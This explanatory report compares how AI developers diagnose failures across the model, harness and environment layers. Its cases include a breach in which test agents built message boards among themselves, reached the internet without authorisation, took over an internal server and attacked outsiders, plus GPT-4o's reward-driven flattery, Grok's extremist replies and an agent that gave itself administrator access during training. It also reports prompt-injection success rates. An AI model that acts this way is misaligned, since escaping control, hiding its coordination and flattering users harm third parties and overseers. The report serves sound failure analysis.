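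OpenAI's companion post, published the same day as the technical report, arranges the same facts differently. The report covers the released products' safeguards in its alignment chapter, although they include prompts, filters and automated reviewers that operate outside the model. The companion post groups those safeguards with the missing monitors and the flaws in the test environment, and treats the models' misalignment separately. Since OpenAI published both groupings, the choice between them was partly an author's and was not settled by the facts or the org chart.

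The division works less well where one kind of failure led to the other. While the server was open, agents in training could use it to get what they needed, and training strengthened whatever behavior earned a reward, so the security hole may have helped produce a model that was better at finding the next one. OpenAI gives both parts of this explanation, but neither chapter of lessons concludes that after an escape during training, someone should examine the model as well as close the hole. The planned response protocol comes closer, because it will treat some security signals as possible signs of misalignment.

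OpenAI describes the missed warnings in the narrative and lists the remedy under incident response in the plan of action, but it gives them no chapter of lessons. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it uses "should" instead of "could" and adds that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes this cause most. IANS advises security departments, so it sees the breach from the perspective of its own specialty, but the dates support its account in this case.

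Both omissions concern matters that no single team would obviously own, and a report organized by specialty could be expected to have gaps there. This is weak evidence that the report's divisions mirror OpenAI's teams, because OpenAI doesn't name who wrote each chapter and had a simpler reason to be brief about who knew what. Attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had subpoenaed it that same week.

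### Which explanations survive?

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. The July leaders seem to have missed a warning, while the staff on June 27 had one in front of them, so a single explanation may not cover both failures.

OpenAI favors the explanation that the warnings became clear only in hindsight. Stuckey wrote that the investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different" from what the company knows now, and this is easy to believe. A company that runs hacking tests must get many alarming alerts that come to nothing, and OpenAI hasn't published how many it received that June. But hindsight can't be the whole explanation if the responders on June 27 really did identify the message board. The technical report may, however, use terms from August to describe something the responders understood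 only dimly in June.

By July 5, agents had already built message boards, reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal server, and staff had noticed at least the first two. The public record therefore shows that the company had precedents for the breach, although a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that it was "unprecedented". That seems right about the outcome, since OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a group of agents attacked outsiders without authorization, but it doesn't explain the missed warnings. The leaders may not have known about the precedents, but that would leave unexplained why nobody told them.

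OpenAI may have missed the connection because of pressure to keep the tests running, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. The hacking tests restarted the day after the rebuilt server came online. At Black Hat, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said that the company was now "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", which implies that security had struggled to keep up with research. But people who thought they had fixed the flaw would also have restarted quickly. No public memo or testimony shows anyone weighing the schedule against the risk, so the public record neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

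The remaining explanation is poor judgment by people who had the facts. It is the most natural explanation for June 27, because the responders knew about the board and the movement through the network and let the run continue. How much they are to blame depends on their instructions. If OpenAI had never told on-call staff to treat notes between agents as a reason to stop a test, that omission was the worse mistake. The company's promise of clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run suggests that its instructions were vague at best. For the July leaders, that explanation can be ruled out only if OpenAI's later account of what they knew is accurate. Even then, they could be faulted for restarting the tests without finding out what the agents had been writing on the server.

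In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs, and that review could settle some of this. On September 16, the company published reports on six other cases and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose such behavior. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues. These rules are for later cases. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its review, if it has finished it. Outsiders still can't tell whether the team that saw the message board in May kept the discovery to itself, sent it to the wrong place, or told somebody who decided it could wait.

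## How have developers explained failures in their chatbots and coding tools?

Outsiders couldn't see the tests in which the break-ins of 2026 began, but when a released product fails, its users notice first and often publish a diagnosis before the developer does. Three such failures are documented well enough to compare: the flattery of users by OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, the outbursts of xAI's chatbot Grok in May and July 2025, and the decline of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in spring 2026. The Claude Code case was mainly a quality problem rather than a safety one, so it is useful here only as an example of how engineers diagnose a fault that spans several layers.

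| Case | What users saw | What the developer blamed | Evidence it published | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flattery and approval of bad ideas | Model (training rewards) and its own launch review | A description of training and review, without measurements | Launch approval; tests for flattery |
| Grok, May | "White genocide" in answers to unrelated questions | Harness (an unauthorized change to the prompt) | The time and general nature of the change | Review of prompt changes; public prompts |
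| Grok, July | Antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler | Harness (old instructions that a code update restored) | Three lines of the prompt | Removed the old code and restructured the system |
| Claude Code | Forgetfulness, repetition, careless code | Product and harness (three separate changes) | Dates, mechanisms and one test result | Testing and gradual release of changes |

### GPT-4o and the training reward

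OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users soon complained that it praised everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reports that it said a cafe for soggy cereal had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot congratulated them for speaking the truth so clearly. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o.

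In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while adjusting the model's default personality. Among other remedies, it promised a choice of several personalities, which would suit a complaint about taste better than one about safety. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and compared the fuller one published on May 2 to a good postmortem of a service outage.

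That second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and that their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

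Adding a modest weight for user feedback could make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 3 on user feedback, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the primary signal counts, the candid answer scores higher. If user feedback gets 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.5, even though the primary signal still has 70%.

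OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurement of how much any one change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The April changes can therefore explain why the flattery got worse, but not why the chatbot was already sycophantic in March.

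Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, mentioned another cause. Georgetown Law quotes him as writing that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects", which would put part of the fault in the harness. OpenAI doesn't discuss the system message as a cause in its longer post, although its first remedy was a new system prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm. That improvement doesn't prove the original message was at fault, because a prompt can also suppress a habit that came from training.

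### Why nobody blocked the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, had experienced staff try it in what the company called "vibe checks", and evaluated its safety. It then ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

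OpenAI's main safety category didn't cover flattery of well-meaning users, so the company treated it as a matter of personality, on which testers could only advise. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

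Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but users in the A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI launched it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day, a measure that the product team followed closely.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the doubters as the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem outside the formal test. But the employees' account implies that one team had diagnosed the problem before the launch and was overruled, while OpenAI's implies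 that the company had no diagnosis by then.

The same idea of what counted as a safety problem seems to have shaped what OpenAI monitored. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into the matter.

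Organizational structure thus probably affected the decision to launch, but there is less sign that it distorted the diagnosis afterward. On the Monday after the launch, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in one room, reviewed the components of the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI then publicly blamed its own training and its own decision to launch, so it doesn't always blame the outer layers to protect its model.

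OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy to its launch tests and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone to verify the fixes independently, and still listed who had authorized the release as an open question.

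TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* reports that in August 2025, soon after the Model Behavior team had raised doubts, OpenAI moved the team's roughly 14 researchers into its larger Post Training group. They now report to the head of the group whose models they judge, a tradeoff similar to the one in OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research.

### Grok and the wrong instructions

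On May 14, 2025, Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident" and promised further checks on employees. xAI also published Grok's prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

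This explanation fits the main symptom well, because a model instructed to raise a subject will tend to raise it. It is less clear whether it also covers Grok's replies that month questioning the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. Two months later, members of Congress wrote to xAI as though the company had blamed that change for the Holocaust replies too. Readers can apply a vague explanation to a failure that the investigators may never have examined.

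On July 8, Grok produced antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the bot restored outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7, and they stayed active for 16 hours. Staff ran ablations, experiments that remove parts to see which ones matter, and identified three lines. These told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI added that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model.

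The ablations are reasonable evidence that Grok would not have behaved this way without the three lines, although xAI gave no figures. They don't show that the model was sound. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so something else must have led Grok from bluntness to Nazism. The posts it was replying to were probably part of the cause, since telling a model to match the tone of an extremist thread encourages extremist replies. But Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without such prompting. xAI wrote that the lines had steered Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances", which raises the question of why those values were so easily overridden.

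Other people pointed to the model itself. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that toxic output was unsurprising from a model initially trained on unfiltered online text, and that such models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, had also pointed to the model's behavior on July 9, two days before the company's statement, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Excessive compliance is a disposition that retraining might reduce, but xAI's description of its fix covers only code and prompts.

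xAI's statement also passes over another instruction. Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that the company had completely rewritten Grok's public prompts, and that a version uploaded on July 6 told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In June, Musk had complained about one of Grok's answers on political violence and promised to work on it. xAI removed the new directive on July 8, according to NPR. Three days later it blamed a similar old line that had returned by accident, and didn't discuss the new line that it had added on purpose. The ablations may have cleared the new line. If they didn't, the investigation stopped at a coding error when it could have gone on to a decision about how Grok should talk.

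*Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, shows why it can be a mistake to end an investigation at the prompt. Most of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of the other responses. An investigator could have blamed the prompt after seeing these figures and looked no further.

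OpenAI then examined the training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality but mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, so removing the prompt had not removed the cause. Grok's behavior may have had a different origin, but xAI also trains its own model and could have looked for the cause in the same way.

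A few days after its July statement, xAI disclosed two more problems (quoted in Willison, 2025). When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that as an AI it had none, then looked up what Musk or xAI might have said on the subject. Although xAI described the model's reasoning in the second case, it again responded by adjusting the prompts, perhaps only because prompts are quick to change.

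*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senators Rosen and Lankford and 14 colleagues, asked about matters that xAI had left out: how the company screened its training data, what tests it ran before an update, and what had become of the checks it promised in May. Those checks were supposed to keep employees from changing the prompt without review. By xAI's account, the July instructions arrived through a code update, which the company did not call unauthorized. Even if the May checks worked perfectly, they may not have applied to that update.

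### Claude Code and its three causes

Claude Code reads, writes and runs code in a programmer's own files. Complaints about it built up through March 2026. The most influential came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, whose analysis of session logs appears in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Laurenzo found that Claude used to read several files before making a change but had begun editing almost immediately, and she linked this to a drop in how much it reasoned.

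Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that Laurenzo was probably misreading part of the data. Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from view, Cherny explained, so the logs would contain less of it even if the model reasoned as much as before. Cherny also pointed to a lower default for "effort", the setting that controls how much the model thinks, and said users could raise it again. Several users answered that they already had and still got careless work.

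Cherny then read five transcripts from one of these exchanges. In a later comment, he confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the default effort level was not the problem. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model set how long it reasons, and was "investigating with the model team".

On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

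| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent, and most kept the default |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug cleared it again on every later turn |
| A prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter output | Worse code; one evaluation fell by 3% |

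The second change best shows how a fault in one layer can look like a fault in another. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can refer back to its reasons for an edit. The software was supposed to clear older reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, it cleared everything but the latest block on each turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw a forgetful model, although the model itself had not changed. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some people used up their allowance unusually fast, because the altered conversations no longer matched the copies that Anthropic stores to make repeated requests cheaper.

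The bug was in the interaction between Claude Code's handling of conversations, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from employees. One changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

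Afterward, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the code repositories involved, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. The company is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories. This fits the idea that defects between components are hard to find by examining any one component alone, though Anthropic did not report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra code.

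Adaptive thinking, which Cherny had suspected, is not among the three causes. Anthropic may have ruled it out, or decided that one of the other changes was responsible for the missing reasoning. One user reported that turning the feature off made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the models themselves were not to blame. That is probably right about the three documented changes, but less certain for the sessions Cherny examined, because the model partly determined how long it spent thinking.

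Much of the anger was about the delay. Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its findings about seven weeks later. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes this delay for leaving users to assume that the problem was their own. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, as saying that "a month to get this out is crummy". It also reports complaints that the company had been "gaslighting" its customers. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power, but the company denies degrading its models on purpose.

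Anthropic says the delay occurred because the three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. At first it couldn't tell the complaints from ordinary variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. This account is credible, but the early explanation may also have slowed the search. The effort setting was one of the causes, and a cause that fits many of the complaints makes the rest easier to dismiss.

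Anthropic also kept giving this explanation publicly after it had learned of another cause. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on April 16, reports that the company answered questions about the complaints by pointing to Cherny's March 6 post about the effort setting. By the time the article appeared, Anthropic had already reversed that setting and fixed the bug that erased Claude's reasoning.

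When users of Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, complained of a similar decline in 2025, its developers looked for a large fault and didn't find one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) instead reports a combination of shifts in behavior and smaller problems, some of which new features had encouraged.

Anthropic's process changes cover only the product and its harness. More employees will use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to its system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model. Changes that might make the tool less intelligent will also get a longer trial and a gradual release.

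### Causes that the official accounts omit

In all three cases, someone at the company publicly suggested a cause that the company's formal explanation later left out. Each omitted cause belongs at least partly to a different layer from the one the company blamed. OpenAI blamed training, but McLaughlin had mentioned the system message. xAI blamed instructions and code, but Musk had said the bot was too compliant. Anthropic blamed the product and harness, but Cherny had suspected a feature that depends on the model's own judgment.

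Companies might prefer an explanation that stays within one layer because one team wrote it, or because it is commercially or legally safer. But investigators may also have tested these suggestions and rejected them, and readers of the published accounts couldn't tell the difference. Anthropic came closest to clarifying this by stating that it had ruled out its programming interface and the systems that run its models, but no company published a full list of the causes it considered and why it rejected each one. There are also only three cases, and when many employees talk in public, one of them is likely to mention something that the final account omits.

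Counting published explanations by layer wouldn't show how often companies misdiagnose failures. Users had drawn too much attention to these failures for developers to ignore them, and developers still chose what to disclose. They may never have produced postmortems for failures that drew less attention or would have been more embarrassing to explain.

A single case can disprove a general claim, such as that developers never blame their own training. It can also show how a mechanism works. In the best-supported example, OpenAI treated flattery as a question of personality, which left the people who noticed it without the power to stop the launch. OpenAI admitted this even though it had reason not to, and its employees separately gave reporters a similar account.

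## How can one test which part of the system caused a failure?

A developer that blames one layer for a failure can check the claim by changing that layer and running the system again. xAI did a simple version of this when it removed lines from Grok's prompt to see which ones mattered. But most failures have several causes, each of which had to be present for the failure to happen, so similar tests might have confirmed other explanations too. One therefore has to define accuracy before comparing how accurate different teams' diagnoses are.

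### Three standards of accuracy

A diagnosis could count as accurate if the fix it suggests prevents the failure from recurring, if independent analysts reach it from the same evidence, or if it correctly predicts how behavior changes when someone alters a layer of the system. The same diagnosis can meet one of these standards and fail another.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether changing one action could turn an AI agent's failed run into a success. The agents had failed tasks in the simulated back office of an online shop, such as calculating refunds for late deliveries. A second model read the record of each failed run, picked one step and proposed a different action there. The researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. They also replayed the agent's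 original action from the same point, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Replacements from the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over replays of the original action, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance.

In one of these cases, an agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Most of the models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five without the change. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five, compared with none without the change. Another model changed a refund just before the email, and the agent failed every time, compared with three successes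 in five without the change. The method can therefore reject a bad fix, but it can also accept two good fixes at different steps.

Agreement among analysts is a weaker standard. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled the component and the step responsible for each of 220 failures. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So even experts with full records disagree fairly often about a single run. When analysts do agree, it may be because they share a habit. Of the models that Canale and Soulis tested, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as the others most often, in 87% of cases, but ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

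The prediction standard is harder to meet by luck. *ProbeAgent* (2026) requires an explanation to state the agent's mistake, where it occurred, what triggered it and what would have corrected it. Researchers then build a related task, called a sibling environment, and check whether the same agent makes the same mistake there. The explanation that Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed it had permission implies a prediction of this kind, and Anthropic's resampling supported that prediction.

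Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about how an agent's history caused its behavior need evidence from such experiments. Somebody who only reads a finished transcript can't tell what caused the failure from what accompanied it. In their example from a set of agent-safety tests, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. The first figure therefore doesn't show that agents are especially weak at handling those responses.

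Prediction is probably the best of the three standards for comparing teams. Two teams' fixes might both prevent a repeat of the failure, but prediction can show that one team found a large contributor and the other found a real but minor one.

### Changing one layer at a time

Layer swapping means keeping the task fixed while changing the model, the harness or the environment one at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this differential testing and advises engineers to rule out the evaluator and the environment before they blame the agent. That order is sensible because a broken test can make a good model look bad. But engineers who find a fault in the environment may stop there and never examine the model. Anthropic's July account of its incidents looks a little like an example of this.

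Suppose model A attacked an outside company from a test network that somebody had left open. Investigators could repeat the task many times with A and with a more cautious model, B, running each on both the open network and a sealed one, and record how often each combination does harm.

| | Sealed network | Open network |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 80% |
| Model B | 0% | 30% |

The investigators need a baseline to divide the 80 points of harm between the environment and the model. Suppose they start from model B on the sealed network, where harm is 0%. If they open the network first, harm rises to 30%, and switching to model A adds another 50 points. If they switch models first, harm stays at 0%, and opening the network then adds all 80 points. The order of the changes alone determines whether the environment contributes 30 points and the model 50, or the environment 80 and the model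 0. Averaging over both orders gives the environment 55 points and the model 25.

This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. It works for any number of parts, but each added part doubles the number of combinations to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies it to five components of an agent's harness, including tool use, memory and planning, which requires 32 combinations. On one set of questions, tool use accounted for 70% of the total effect, while adding planning made the agent slightly worse on average. An investigation of six layers with one alternative for each would need 64 combinations.

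The average is partly a convention. In the example, opening the network adds 30 points even with model B, and switching to model A adds nothing while the network is sealed. The other 50 points appear only when the network is open and the model is A, so no experiment can show which layer they belong to. The Shapley method assigns half to each.

The starting point also matters. Each row of the next table compares the same failure, in which model A does harm in 80% of runs on an open network, with a different case.

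| Starting point | Environment's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed network, model B | 55 points | 25 points |
| Sealed network, a model that never does harm | 40 points | 40 points |
| Sealed network, model A | 80 points | 0 points |
| Open network, model B | 0 points | 50 points |

Replacing B with a model that never does harm makes the split even, because all 80 points then depend on having both the open network and model A. The last two rows show what teams find if they can vary only one layer. A security team that keeps model A and seals the network finds that the environment accounts for all the harm. An alignment team that leaves the network open and swaps in model B finds that the model accounts for most of it. Both measurements are correct, but the two shares add up to 130 points, more than the 80 points of total harm. Two teams could therefore disagree because each changed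 the layer it controls, even if neither reasoned badly or protected colleagues.

It seems safer to publish the harm rate for every combination and let readers make their own comparisons than to use the developer's intentions as the starting point. There is a case for using intentions, and if the developer intended both a sealed network and a model that never attacks outsiders, the even split applies. But intentions are often vague, and a company could choose them after the fact to suit the conclusion it prefers. Publishing every rate would take cooperation, since the people who can change a network setting usually can't supply a different version of the model.

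### What real swaps have found

The effect of one layer often depends on another in practice too. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the files, messages and settings they had to handle. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded against two of the models in two of the harnesses.

| | OpenClaw harness | Nanobot harness |
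|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% |

Switching from MiniMax M3 to GLM-5.2 raises the success rate of attacks by 23.5 points on the OpenClaw harness but lowers it by 14.2 points on Nanobot. Investigators who tested the models on only one harness would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer, depending on which harness they used.

Averages can hide such effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models in four setups, including a direct call to the model with no harness. Over 60,112 evaluations, the choice of setup explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. Yet on a test of sycophancy, one harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. That harness broke questions into parts and usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the models were no longer answering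 quite the same question. Changing the format from multiple choice to open answers was enough to move some scores by 5 to 20 points, so swapping harnesses isolates the harness's effect only if the task stays the same.

The range of models and harnesses tested also affects which layer looks decisive. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports a 16.8-point spread between the best and worst of 12 models in one harness, but only 4.9 to 7.2 points between harnesses with the same model. Its conclusion that the model is the dominant factor is fair for the systems it covers, but a poor enough harness can matter more than any choice of model. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each of four models in each of four harnesses. On a set of multi-day office tasks, the model Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness and 12.0 in Codex CLI. Every Codex CLI run ended normally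 with a result that the grader could read, so an alarm for crashed runs would have missed the problem.

A harness can also change how a model fails. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models in both a shared harness and the one associated with each model's family. When the task was to gather the necessary evidence and take one correct action, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 61.1% of cases with its own harness and 49.6% with the shared one. When the right response was to investigate and then do nothing, it did worse with its own harness, succeeding in 49.1% of cases compared with 56.0%. An investigator who generalized from one kind of case would be wrong about whether the harness helps or hurts in the other.

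### OpenAI's harness experiment

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation in which the breach began. OpenAI reports that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from one of OpenAI's released products. The breach happened without those protections.

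OpenAI's technical report attributes the result to the production ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the production Codex harness in a later one. The later passage says the rate fell to less than one percent of the baseline, which was measured with the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI may have tested both harnesses and found similar effects, or it may have described one experiment in two ways. It calls the Codex result preliminary, gives only the ratio without the underlying rates or the number of runs, and doesn't identify the model. OpenAI stopped running the research model behind most of the breach on July 25, so the later test may have used another one.

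If the result holds, the absence of the harness and prompt was probably an important but-for cause of the failure. But OpenAI changed both together, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If most of the protection came from that wording, it depends on the model following the prompt, and a model with different training might not follow it as well.

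The result also doesn't show that the model was sound. In the invented example, sealing the network reduces model A's harm to zero, but A still attacks in 80% of runs when it has the chance. A protective harness can similarly hide a disposition. OpenAI has separate evidence that the disposition existed. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, which the site's interface didn't allow. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to give itself administrator access, and changed the time. It was rewarded for this. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

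Running other models with the same lightweight prompts would help separate the model's effect from that of the prompts. If the other models rarely attacked anything, the research model's training would seem to be a large part of the problem, but if they attacked about as often as it did, the prompts would seem more to blame. Anthropic ran several models through one simulated hacking task, which showed how much the model mattered in that setting but not how much a better harness would have helped. The other company's experiment did roughly the reverse, varying the harness and keeping the model fixed.

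### How accurate is automated diagnosis?

Developers produce far more transcripts than people can read, so researchers have tried using AI models to diagnose failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) started this line of work with Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 systems in which several agents with different roles work together. The diagnosing model reads the transcript and has to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step.

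Chen and colleagues later built a similar benchmark, TraceElephant, with fuller records and the option to re-run the system. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When. *VERSE* (2026) planted one fault at a time in runs that had succeeded, so the true cause was known in advance.

| Test | Correct component | Exact step |
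|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in May 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted cases, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted cases, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Planted faults in *VERSE*, first choice of component | 62.0% | 36.9% |

Models have become much better at finding the component that caused a failure, but they still miss the exact step about two thirds of the time. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a component is an agent or module in most of them and a layer of the harness in *VERSE*. The October retest by Zheng and colleagues was also small. Its percentages for the hand-crafted cases are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, which suggests that there were only 28 such cases.

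In *VERSE*, the diagnosing model could name several layers as possible causes of a failure. Its list averaged 2.9 layers and included the right one 98.7% of the time. A company deciding which teams to call in may find such a list more useful than a single guess.

A method can also score well without analyzing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that on two sets of customer-service failures, a rule that always picks the last step is right 88% and 96% of the time. The rule is less useful for repairs. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its repairs raised the agent's success rate by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it could choose which step to change.

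Experiments can also count too many steps as causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in a failed run, re-runs what follows, and counts the step as a cause if at least one replacement leads to success. Since agents sometimes recover by chance, this rule will label some harmless steps as causes unless researchers also replay the original action for comparison.

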